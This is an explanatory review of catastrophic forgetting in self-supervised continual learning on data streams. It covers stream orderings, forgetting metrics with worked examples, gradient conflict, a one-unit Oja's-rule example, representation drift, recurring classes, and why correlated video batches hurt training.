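# Catastrophic forgetting in unsupervised learning on non-iid data streams, and why pretrained-network baselines degrade over time

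## What does it mean to learn without labels from a stream, and how is forgetting measured?

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to quickly and drastically lose what it learned from earlier data when it trains on new data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also calls it catastrophic interference, a term that goes back to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to prevent this loss, so that a network can keep adding knowledge as its data change.

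Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022) noted in their review *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* that most work on continual learning assumes labels, meaning that someone has marked each training picture as, say, a cat or a lorry. Learning is harder when the data have no labels, arrive in an order nobody chose, and pass only once. In *SCALE*, Yu, Guo and colleagues give the example of a camera on a moving vehicle. The order of its pictures depends on the route, and nobody can predict when the surroundings will change or how smoothly.

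### From shuffled data to a stream

A neural network computes its output from its input using weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Each training step computes a loss (a number that is large when the output is bad) on a small batch of examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In ordinary training, engineers shuffle the whole dataset and run through it many times, and each run is called an epoch. Shuffling makes every batch a small random sample of the whole dataset, so the examples are close to independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

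In a stream, data arrive one sample or one small batch at a time, and no one can reshuffle the full dataset. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes natural streams, such as real-time sensor readings, from artificial ones, where a dataset is too big to load all at once. The usual constraints are a single pass, memory that grows more slowly than the stream, and a model that is ready for use at any moment. The memory limit matters a great deal because, as Bagus and colleagues point out, without it one could store every sample and retrain whenever a decision is due, using resources that grow at least in proportion to the number of samples.

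The source of a stream's data may switch abruptly, shift gradually, or return to an earlier state. Researchers who work with image collections imitate these changes by controlling the order in which classes appear. Yu and colleagues used the first five orders below; the sixth comes from work on video.

| Stream | Order of arrival (letters stand for classes) |
|---|---|
| Shuffled (i.i.d.) | C A D B A C B D C A B D |
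| Sequential classes | A A A A B B B B C C C C |
| Blurred boundaries | A A A B A B B B C B C C |
| Unequal lengths | A A B B B B B B C C C C |
| Several classes at once | A B B A A B C D D C D C |
| Ordered video | many near-identical frames of one scene, then of the next |

The order of the data alone affects the result. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a shuffled stream and a stream that presented two classes at a time were easier to learn from than streams that presented one class after another.

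Ordered video differs most from shuffled data. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) trained networks on recordings of people walking through cities. Each batch is a window of $B$ consecutive frames that advances by $s$ frames per training step, so neighbouring batches share $B-s$ frames. A frame stays in the window for about $B/s$ steps and does not return. They measured redundancy as the average similarity between images in the same batch, where 1 means the same direction in feature space and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.665 for the video and 0.004 for shuffled photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

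### Training without labels

Without labels, a network needs another training target, which self-supervised learning takes from the data themselves. The part of the network worth keeping is the encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h=f(x)$, called its representation. In a good representation, images of similar things are close together, so a very simple classifier can later tell the classes apart.

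SimCLR, introduced by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, for example, makes two altered views of each image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into a representation $h$. A small extra network, the projection head $g$, then maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z=g(h)$, and the loss acts on $z$. After training, the head is discarded and the encoder is kept. Chen and colleagues found that training with a nonlinear head makes the layer before it, which is kept, considerably more useful.

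The colour distortion is there because two crops of one photograph tend to have nearly the same mix of colours. Without it, a network could match the crops by colour alone and learn nothing about the objects.

The loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named and analysed in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Contrastive losses as such are older. Take $N$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$, of which exactly one, the positive $x_+$, belongs with a given context $c$, while the other $N-1$ are negatives from the general pool. A learned function $f(x,c)$ gives each sample a positive score, and the loss is

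$$\mathcal{L}_N=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f(x_{+},c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right candidate, so minimising the loss trains the model to pick that candidate out of $N$. Van den Oord and colleagues also proved that the information shared by $x$ and $c$ is at least $\log N-\mathcal{L}_N$. Since the loss cannot be negative, this lower bound cannot exceed $\log N$, which is about 2.3 for ten candidates and 9.0 for 8,192.

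In SimCLR the context is one view of an image and the positive is the other view. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ views, and for a matching pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $k$ runs over all the other views in the batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The total averages this over all matching pairs, in both directions.

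The negatives come from the batch, and in a stream the batch may contain consecutive frames of the same video. Suppose a batch holds two images, $\tau$ is 0.5, and a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner. If its similarities to the two views of the other image are 0.1 and −0.1, the loss is about 0.29. If the other image is the next frame of the same video, both similarities may be 0.85, and the loss rises to about 1.03. Training then pushes apart two pictures of the same thing. Batch size also matters. Chen and colleagues used 4,096 images per batch by default and up to 8,192, which gives 16,382 negatives for every positive pair, while experiments on streams often have ten new images at a time.

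Other objectives don't compare images with negatives. Non-contrastive methods only pull the two views together. They keep the network from giving every image the same vector by treating its two branches differently or by requiring the features to vary and not duplicate one another. Masked methods hide patches of an image and train the network to fill them in from the visible ones. Reconstruction methods such as autoencoders compress the whole input into a smaller representation and train the network to rebuild the input from it. Martinović and colleagues suggest that one reason masked training held up better than contrastive training on their video is that it handles each image separately.

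### Offline and online

"Continual self-supervised learning" covers two problems. In the offline version, the data come as a sequence of tasks, usually groups of classes. The learner gets each task whole, may train on it for many epochs, and receives a signal when the next one begins. Labels serve only to divide the dataset into tasks, and the network never receives them. In the online version, the learner gets the data in a single pass of small batches, with no signal at task boundaries. *CLA* (Cignoni, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the learner may still take several training steps on a batch while it is present, three in the paper's main experiments, but cannot go back to it later unless it has stored the samples.

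Most published methods address the offline version, according to the survey *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026). CaSSLe, a well-known offline method, depends on task boundaries because it freezes a copy of the encoder at each one and uses that copy as a reference for what the network should preserve. Without boundaries, it has no set point for making the copy, and it performed poorly when Yu and colleagues ran it without task labels.

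A paper may call a method "online" even if some of its training happens offline. *CLIMB* (Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort, 2026) examines PCMC, a method its developers present as online. PCMC starts with offline pretraining, interrupts the stream for "sleep phases" of 200 epochs on its stored data, and lets that store grow without limit. Interpreting a method's accuracy therefore requires knowing what the method was allowed to do, including how many images it processed in total.

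### The benchmark datasets

The standard benchmark is Split CIFAR-100, which is built from CIFAR-100, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 100 classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. The usual online setup randomly divides the classes into 20 tasks of five. With ten images per batch, each task lasts at most 250 batches.

However, papers differ in how they divide CIFAR-100 into tasks. Lefebvre and colleagues also used 50 and 100 tasks, and a version in which the number of classes per task varies at random between 1 and 12. *CARES* (2026) uses five tasks of 20 classes with blurred boundaries, and gives boundary information during training to methods that need it. Yu and colleagues used the 20 coarse categories into which CIFAR-100 groups its classes, which is an easier test. CIFAR-100 scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

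Split ImageNet-100 divides 100 ImageNet classes into tasks in the same way, but its photographs are larger and more varied. Both benchmarks are artificial streams, in which the classes arrive in sequence but the pictures within a task are unrelated to each other.

Two other datasets keep the order of real video. CORe50 contains short clips of 50 hand-held household objects, recorded in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. Stream-51 contains video frames from 51 object categories in their original order. Both are closer to a robot's camera feed, but they are not the standard tests for learning without labels. The purely visual benchmarks that Masip and colleagues list as common are all collections of photographs split by class.

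### Turning an encoder into a score

An encoder trained without labels doesn't predict classes, so experimenters test its features indirectly. For a linear probe, they freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features for a set of labelled images. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Probe accuracy is the share of separate test images it classifies correctly. The k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) test needs no further training. It finds the $k$ labelled images whose features are closest to those of the test image and predicts the class by a vote among their labels. Yu and colleagues set $k$ to 50. The linear probe measures how well flat boundaries separate the classes in feature space, whereas kNN measures how often images with similar features belong to the same class.

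Both can understate what an encoder has learned. Van den Oord and colleagues tested features of recorded speech by using them to predict which of 41 speech sounds was present. A linear probe scored 64.6%, and a classifier with one hidden layer scored 72.5% on the same features. For masked training in particular, Masip and colleagues consider fine-tuning the whole network on the labelled task a fairer test than a probe.

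A more important limitation is that the probe doesn't measure whether a classifier trained earlier in the stream would still work. The experimenter trains a fresh probe at each checkpoint, using labelled images of the old classes, so it measures only whether the features still separate those classes. The difference can be large. Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, trained networks with labels on Split CIFAR-100, mixing stored old samples into the new batches. The classifier trained along the stream ended at 28.2% accuracy. A fresh probe on the same features reached 44.9%, close to the 45.8% from shuffled training, so most of the loss was in the classifier.

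### Measuring forgetting: a worked example

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. The example below gives these accuracies, in per cent, for an invented encoder trained on a stream of three tasks. The probe always chooses among the classes of all three tasks.

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
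|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 70 | 40 | 36 |
| After task 2 | 60 | 72 | 42 |
| After task 3 | 54 | 66 | 74 |

The entries above the diagonal are accuracies on classes that have not yet appeared in the stream. They are well above zero because general features, such as edges and textures, also help with unfamiliar objects. Even with an untrained encoder with random weights, Cignoni and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 15.4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%.

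*Final accuracy* is the average of the last row:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{T,j}=\frac{54+66+74}{3}\approx 64.7.$$

*Accuracy averaged over the stream* takes, after each task, the mean over the tasks seen so far, and then averages those means:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_{i,j}=\frac{70+66+64.7}{3}\approx 66.9.$$

*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) argues for this second number because an online learner should be usable at any point, and a score taken at the end cannot show whether it is. The term "average accuracy" can be confusing because it means the final score in the survey by Masip and colleagues but the stream average in the paper by Cignoni and colleagues.

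*Forgetting* compares the best accuracy a task ever had with its accuracy at the end. Let $m_j$ be the highest accuracy in column $j$ of the table. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) averages the drop from that peak to the last row:

$$\frac{(m_1-a_{T,1})+\dots+(m_{T-1}-a_{T,T-1})}{T-1}=\frac{(70-54)+(72-66)}{2}=11.$$

The calculation excludes the last task because no training follows it. The result can't be negative in this form, because the maximum includes the final row. An earlier definition, in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018), takes the maximum over past checkpoints only, so the result can be negative, which means that later training improved an old task.

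Low forgetting alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because an encoder that never changes has exactly zero forgetting on this table, even if its weights are random. We therefore also need *learning accuracy*, the average of the diagonal, which measures how well the network did on each task just after training on it. In the example, it is $(70+72+74)/3=72$.

All these figures depend on when accuracy is tested. Testing only at the end of each task misses any temporary drop in between, so Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also tested after every batch. They compared two supervised methods, MIR and SCR, which both store old samples. MIR's final accuracy was about one point higher, but SCR led by about nine points on a measure that includes the lowest accuracy each old task fell to during training.

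### Why two curves from one encoder can point in opposite directions

Papers usually plot accuracy against progress through the stream, and the shape of the curve depends on which classes are in the test. The invented encoder's average accuracy falls from 70 to 66 to 64.7 if the test covers only the tasks seen so far, but rises from 48.7 to 58 to 64.7 if it covers all three tasks from the start.

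Accuracy on all classes starts low because the test includes classes the network has not been trained on yet, and it rises as those classes arrive. Yu and colleagues test this way, so the rising curves they report for their method combine new learning with any forgetting. The test on classes seen so far covers only the task just learned at first, then also includes older, partly forgotten tasks. In most papers this test also gets harder over time, because the classifier chooses only among the classes seen so far. With 20 tasks of five classes each, guessing gives 20% accuracy after the first task and 1% after the last, so accuracy can fall even if the network does not change.

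The ordinary forgetting measure picks up the same effect, as Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues point out: part of the drop on an old task comes from the larger choice of answers. They therefore also report *cumulative forgetting*. Let $b_k^t$ be the accuracy of the network at time $t$ on the pooled test images of tasks 1 to $k$, when it may answer only with classes from those tasks. The measure is

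$$\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\left(\max_{i\le t}b_k^i-b_k^t\right),$$

with time counted in completed tasks. Each difference compares scores on the same images with the same options, so what remains is closer to a loss of ability.

A curve over the classes seen so far does not have to fall, however. In the supervised experiments just described, the method that scored 28.2% at the end had averaged 36.6% over the stream, which is the expected decline. CLIMB, the label-free method of Lefebvre and colleagues, instead averaged 47.5% over the stream and scored 52.9% at the end on Split ImageNet-100 with 20 tasks. They state that they test on the classes seen so far. If so, their encoder, which started from random weights, must have gained more from new data than it lost to forgetting and the growing number of classes combined.

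## Why does training on new samples overwrite what was learned from old ones?

A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of weights. A training step on new data changes those weights to lower the loss on that data, without accounting for how the change affects performance on old data. How much the network forgets depends on whether the old and new data require similar or opposite weight changes.

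### When gradients conflict

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights together, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of the loss on old and new data. A step on new data moves the weights to $\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the old loss changes by about

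$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta')-L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{new}}\rangle.$$

The inner product on the right multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When the sum is positive, the step on new data also lowers the old loss, and when it is negative, the old loss rises and the network forgets. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) used the sign of this product to define transfer and interference between two training examples. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (Du, 2025) applied the argument to successive phases of a stream.

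Suppose a network has only two weights, and the loss gradients are $g_{\text{old}}=(2,1)$ on old data and $g_{\text{new}}=(-1,1)$ on new data, so their inner product is −1. With a step size of 0.1, a step on new data lowers the new loss by about 0.2 and raises the old loss by about 0.1. If the batch holds equal amounts of old and new data, the gradient is the average, $(0.5,1)$, and a step of the same size lowers the old loss by about 0.2 and the new loss by about 0.05. The first components have opposite signs and partly cancel in the average, while the second components are equal and stay the same.

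When training data are shuffled, a single batch may lean towards one kind of data, but later batches soon lean the other way and undo most of the harm. The weights eventually settle where the average gradient is zero, although the gradients for the old and new data may each be nonzero. If only new data then arrive, the old data's gradient no longer balances the new data's, and the weights move away from that point.

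*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports a direct test on a trainable model of an electrical circuit. The experimenters gradually changed the second task from a copy of the first into its reverse. As they did, the two tasks' gradients came to point in opposing directions, and forgetting increased.

Du's experiments with rotated handwritten digits suggest that conflict also depends on the loss. The digits arrived in five pairs, from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9. A network trained to classify the digits scored 99.4% on the first pair just after learning it, but 41.3% at the end of the stream. An autoencoder trained on the same stream often reconstructed earlier digits better at the end than just after training on them. Du attributes this to structure the digits share, which lets training on later pairs improve reconstruction of earlier ones.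 The classifier always chooses among all ten digits, so raising its scores for 8 and 9 can lower those for 0 and 1. Du did not report measured inner products for these streams, so only the outcomes support this explanation.

### When the old gradient is close to zero

After thorough training on old data, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no forgetting from the next step, whatever the new data are. Forgetting then depends on the curvature of the old loss, meaning how quickly its gradient grows as the weights move away from the minimum. A total change $\Delta$ in the weights raises the old loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, where the Hessian matrix $H$ describes this curvature.

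Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that this second-order estimate captured the early rise in the old loss, while the first-order one captured little of it. Curvature is high in very few directions, so a random change to the weights would almost always miss them, but nearly 10% of the change from new training lay along the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature. This alignment caused about a thousand times more forgetting than a random change of the same size would have. The alignment appeared even when the old task was recognising images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

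Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the weights learned in earlier training. These weights pass signals mainly through a few strong directions, and both the old curvature and the new gradients depend on those directions. In their analysis of linear networks, the effect is minimal with one layer and increases sharply with a second.

The first-order formula still applies along the way, as long as it uses the gradients at the current weights. Once a few steps have moved the weights off the minimum, $g_{\text{old}}$ is no longer zero and can conflict with $g_{\text{new}}$. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, added up the effects of all the later steps and proved that the expected rise in the training loss of an old task is at most

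$$-G+\frac{\beta L^2}{2}\sum_t\eta_t^2.$$

Here $G$ is the expected sum of $\eta_t\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{new}}\rangle$ over those steps, $\beta$ is an upper limit on the curvature, and $L$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients.

They also estimated $G$ on Split CIFAR-100. With a constant step size, it was large and positive, which on its own would predict that old tasks improve. When the step size shrank throughout the sequence, forgetting was closer to $-G$, and the two varied similarly from task to task. The inner product therefore predicts forgetting well only when steps are small.

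### A worked example: one unit and two directions

The smallest label-free learner that forgets is a single unit trained by Oja's rule, which dates from 1982. The unit has a weight vector $w$ and responds to an input $x$ with the number $y=w\cdot x$. After each input, the rule changes the weights:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,y\,(x-y\,w).$$

The product $yw$ is the unit's reconstruction of the input, and $x-yw$ is the error. *Normative framework for deriving neural networks with multi-compartmental neurons and non-Hebbian plasticity* (2023) explains that the rule amounts to gradient descent on the reconstruction error. With suitable data, $w$ converges to the direction in which the inputs vary most. *ODE-Inspired Analysis for the Biological Version of Oja's Rule* (2019) analyses this process for i.i.d. inputs, but the inputs in an ordered stream are not i.i.d.

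Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the unit has already learned the first direction, $e_1=(1,0)$, almost perfectly. Its weight vector has length 1 and makes a small angle $a$ with $e_1$, so $w=(\cos a,\sin a)$. From now on the stream delivers only $e_2=(0,1)$. The response is $y=\sin a$, and the rule gives

$$\Delta w=\eta\sin a\cos a\,(-\sin a,\cos a).$$

The vector in brackets is at right angles to $w$, so for small steps the weight vector keeps its length and turns by $\Delta a=\eta\sin a\cos a$. Therefore $\tan a$ grows by $\eta\tan a$ per sample, and by a factor of $e^{\eta n}$ over $n$ samples. With $\eta=0.05$, $\tan a$ goes from 0.1 to 10 in $\ln(100)/0.05\approx 92$ samples. The squared overlap with the old direction $e_1$, $\cos^2 a$, measures how much of that direction remains in $w$.

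| Samples of $e_2$ seen | 0 | 23 | 46 | 69 | 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tan a$ | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.15 | 9.95 |
| Squared overlap with $e_1$ | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Forgetting starts slowly because the unit changes in proportion to its response, and at first it barely responds to $e_2$. A test after 23 samples would show little forgetting, but most of the forgetting happens within the next 46 samples.

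The gradients for $e_1$ and $e_2$ are exactly opposite in this example. The reconstruction loss is $\tfrac12\sin^2 a$ on $e_1$ and $\tfrac12\cos^2 a$ on $e_2$. These always add up to ½, so any change in $a$ that lowers one loss raises the other by the same amount.

In the simplest form of replay, a fraction $r$ of the training samples are stored copies of $e_1$. Each copy turns the weight vector back by $\eta\sin a\cos a$, so the average growth rate of $\tan a$ becomes $\eta(1-2r)$. With $r=0.25$, the same loss takes 184 samples instead of 92. Only 138 of those are new, so the unit can train on 50% more new samples before reaching that loss, but this takes twice as many updates. With $r=0.5$, the average drift is zero.

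An evenly shuffled stream also has $r=0.5$. Its steps still push in both directions, but after 92 samples $\tan a$ has typically risen or fallen by a factor of only about 1.6, compared with 100 on the ordered stream. This smaller change limits forgetting, but it also means the unit does not learn $e_2$. In *Integrating Present and Past in Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Zhang, Charlin and colleagues (2024) describe this as a dilemma between stability (keeping performance on past tasks) and plasticity (learning the present one).

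Real networks have more capacity, but spare capacity only helps if new learning uses it and leaves the rest unchanged. *Speeding up PCA with priming* (2021) describes Sanger's rule, which extends Oja's rule by having each further unit learn from what the earlier units leave unexplained. The first unit still follows Oja's rule exactly, so on this stream it would still turn towards $e_2$. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) gives a condition for preserving the old outputs of one layer. If the layer's weight matrix changes by $\Delta W$, its output for an old input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$, so any update with $\Delta W x=0$ for every old input leaves the old outputs exactly as they were. Such updates exist when the old inputs do not span all the directions available to the layer.

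The example also leaves out nonlinearity and depth, the latter of which strengthens forgetting in the analysis by Peng and colleagues. Echeveste and Gros (2014), in *Generating functionals for computational intelligence*, simulated a nonlinear unit with a different rule that, like Oja's, limits the weights. The unit learned quickly from random weights but much more slowly once it had adapted, and it resisted unlearning when the inputs changed. The speed of forgetting in the table is therefore specific to Oja's rule.

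Contrastive training can also make a network lose old distinctions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ideal solution spreads the current task's images evenly over all directions in feature space. If the batch contains no old images, the loss doesn't separate them from the new ones, so the two sets can overlap.

### Have the old features gone, or only moved?

Accuracy on old classes can fall because the encoder no longer extracts the features that distinguish them. It can also fall because of what researchers call representation drift, where those features move to different parts of the encoder's output and the classifier no longer matches them. For example, an encoder might have two units, one that detects $e_1$ and one that detects $e_2$. If later training makes the units swap roles, a classifier fitted earlier gives wrong answers even though the encoder still detects both. If both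 units end up detecting $e_2$, no classifier can recover $e_1$.

Suppose training changes the old representation $h$ to $h'=Ah$, where $A$ is a matrix. A linear classifier $W$ fitted to $h$ may fail on $h'$, but if $A$ has an inverse, the classifier $WA^{-1}$ gives exactly the old answers. Refitting a linear probe on old labelled images searches for such a classifier. The accuracy it restores was lost because the representation drifted away from the one $W$ was fitted to, and any remaining drop means that the features have become harder to separate with a linear classifier.

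Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used this test on networks trained with labels. They split CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, into two tasks. Training on the second task cut the network's accuracy on the first from 85% to 63%, but a refitted probe lost only 5.7 points. Probes on the two earliest blocks gained about a point. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% after all ten tasks, while a refitted probe reached 64.8%.

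*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) examined individual features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. After later training, many features that had been active for old images no longer were. A linear map fitted from the new representation back to the old one recovered a large share of them. With plain sequential training, recovery weakened somewhat as more tasks followed. Every feature remained at least partly predictable from the new representation, but the test was lenient, since any success at all in predicting a feature counted.

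However, a high probe score doesn't prove that the features learned from a particular task survived, because other tasks may have taught the network equally useful ones. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compared what a network lost with what it had gained from the task. In the notation of the previous section, the relative forgetting of task $j$ after $n$ more tasks is

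$$\frac{a_{j,j}-a_{j+n,j}}{a_{j,j}-a_{j-1,j}}.$$

The invented encoder scored 40 on task 2 before training on it, 72 just afterwards and 66 at the end. It lost 6 of the 32 points it had gained, so its relative forgetting was 0.19. Hess and colleagues used labels to train networks on 19 five-class tasks from a set of small ImageNet pictures. Except on the first few tasks, relative forgetting was close to 1 for both the probe and the original classifier, which means the features lost nearly everything that a task had added.

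For each of the first nine tasks, they then trained a second network on the same sequence without that task. Just after the task, the original network scored 12 to 23 points higher than the second network on the task's classes. By the end of the sequence, it scored only 0.1 to 2.3 points higher. Training on the other tasks alone could therefore account for almost all of the original network's remaining performance on those classes.

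This loss also affects classes the network has never seen. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task and joined the features of all the copies, so that nothing could be forgotten. On a task outside the sequence, a probe on the joined features scored 36.5 points above an untrained network, while a probe on the ordinary network's features scored 24.9 points above it.

Davari and colleagues found that old classes often remain separable, while Hess and colleagues found that features specific to a task mostly disappear. Both can be true because photographs of different classes share many features. Even drift alone is a practical problem, because a system that kept its old classifier but not its old labelled images cannot refit that classifier.

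### When old classes come back

In most benchmarks each class appears in one task and never returns, whereas a robot in a building sees the same rooms and objects repeatedly. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether networks trained with labels, but without stored samples, can build up knowledge when classes recur.

They first trained a network on a task of five CIFAR-100 classes and then on a series of distractor tasks, which used other classes and scrambled pixel positions. Accuracy on the original task collapsed during the distractors, even when the task returned every five tasks. They also measured accuracy after one extra epoch of training on the original task. This accuracy fell only slowly during the distractors and rose over time if the task returned regularly, so the network had kept something that helped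 it relearn the task it seemed to have forgotten.

In the longer sequences, each task contained a few randomly drawn classes, and testing covered all classes throughout. If each task contains $C$ of $N$ equally likely classes, a given class returns every $N/C$ tasks on average, or every five tasks for CIFAR-10 with two classes per task. The sequences had 500 tasks for three sets of small greyscale images and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

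Accuracy showed only the usual forgetting during the first few tasks, but over hundreds of tasks it rose on every dataset. On handwritten digits, most versions matched the accuracy of shuffled training. In a test with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes, networks reached more than half the accuracy of shuffled training when classes returned at least once every ten tasks. The single unit above could not accumulate knowledge like this because its two gradients have nothing in common. In a larger network, whatever the tasks share can build up while the conflicting parts are repeatedly learned and overwritten.

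In another experiment, Lesort and colleagues gave each CIFAR-100 class its own probability of appearing in a task and varied the width of the network. Accuracy was much lower on rare classes. The table gives average accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks.

| Chance of appearing in a task | Narrowest network | 16 times wider |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4% | 32.0% |
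| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Below 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Frequent classes get part of their score because they are often in the current task. Even so, accuracy was higher than if the network had forgotten each class as soon as its task ended, though far lower than if it had never forgotten. More training per task helped up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned.

The most reliable version also depended on labels to block changes to the outputs of classes absent from the current batch, so the results do not carry over directly to learning without labels. Recurrence by itself was not enough either. When Lesort and colleagues restricted which pairs of classes could appear in the same task, accuracy depended on which pairs they allowed, because a network without stored samples is not directly trained to tell two classes apart if they never appear together.

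## Is every loss on a stream forgetting?

A network may never learn to tell apart two classes that never appear together, in which case confusing them is not forgetting. Other problems on a stream also lower accuracy without erasing anything the network has learned, and a method that only protects old knowledge does not solve them.

### Too little training

Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022), in *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, built a separate stream for each of three problems: inefficient use of data, resemblance between neighbouring samples, and gradual change in the kinds of objects shown. On all three they trained SimSiam, a self-supervised method without negatives. SimSiam passes two altered views of an image through the encoder, which gives $z_1$ and $z_2$. A small extra network $g$ then predicts each from the other:

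$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathrm{sg}(z_1)^{\top}g(z_2)-\mathrm{sg}(z_2)^{\top}g(z_1).$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that training treats the term in brackets as a fixed target.

The efficiency test used photographs from Flickr. One network saw each image once and discarded it. Another also saw the stream once but kept the latest 64,000 images in a buffer, from which it drew random batches while waiting for new data. A third made many passes over all the images, which a stream does not allow. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

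| Images in the stream | Each image used once | One pass with a buffer | Many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 32.2% | 41.8% | 41.7% (10 passes) |
| 5 million | 14.5% | 41.0% | 41.8% (40 passes) |
| 1 million | 8.0% | 36.4% | 41.7% (200 passes) |

The networks in the last two columns all received 780,000 updates. Those in the first column received a tenth, a fortieth and a two-hundredth of that, so the lowest-scoring network had about 3,900. In the 20-million-image run, the buffer held only the newest 0.3% of the stream at any time. It could not have protected early knowledge by replaying early images, so the gain of almost ten points must have come mainly from the extra updates.

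A real camera or internet connection often delivers data more slowly than a network can train on it, which leaves time for such updates. Cignoni and colleagues also stress that self-supervised learning usually needs a lot of computation, while a single pass allows only a few steps per batch. They conclude that fast adaptation deserves attention alongside forgetting.

### When neighbouring samples look alike

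In a contrastive loss, the gradient shows how correlated batches do harm. For a view $i$, let $p_k$ be the share of view $k$ in the sum in SimCLR's denominator. If $k$ is a negative, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{i,j}}{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)}=\frac{p_k}{\tau},$$

so the more a negative resembles view $i$, the harder training pushes the two apart. In the earlier example of a batch with two images, the negatives' combined share is 0.25 when the other image shows something else. It rises to 0.64 when the other image is the next frame of the same video. The push is about two and a half times as strong exactly when it separates two pictures of the same thing.

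SimSiam, which uses no negatives, also fails on ordered video. Purushwalkam and colleagues built two streams from Kinetics, a set of short clips of human actions, by taking 16 or 64 frames from each clip and putting the clips one after another. They built a third from KrishnaCAM, nine months of first-person video recorded by a graduate student. As a control, they trained on the same frames in random order. Every network used each sample in its stream five times on average. Random guessing on the ImageNet test would give 0.1% accuracy.

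| Stream | Original order | With a buffer of the latest 64,000 frames | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, 16 frames per clip | 17.7% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Kinetics, 64 frames per clip | 8.0% | 9.8% | 31.4% |
| KrishnaCAM | 0.4% | 1.7% | 19.2% |

The frames in each row are the same, so their order alone accounts for the difference between the second and last columns. Purushwalkam and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. Suppose that two neighbouring samples are highly correlated with probability $p$, and two samples $d$ steps apart with probability $p^d$. The chance that a random pair from $b$ consecutive samples is correlated is then

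$$P(b,p)=\frac{2}{b(b-1)}\sum_{d=1}^{b-1}(b-d)\,p^{d}.$$

(Their printed formula has a different exponent, apparently by mistake, since the approximation they derive from it fits the version above.) With $p=0.99$, about half of all pairs in a batch of 256 consecutive frames are correlated. Drawing the batch at random from the latest 64,000 frames instead reduces this share to 0.3%. With $p=0.9999$, it reduces the share only from 99% to 26%. A buffer of recent frames therefore helps little when the scene hardly changes, as in much of KrishnaCAM.

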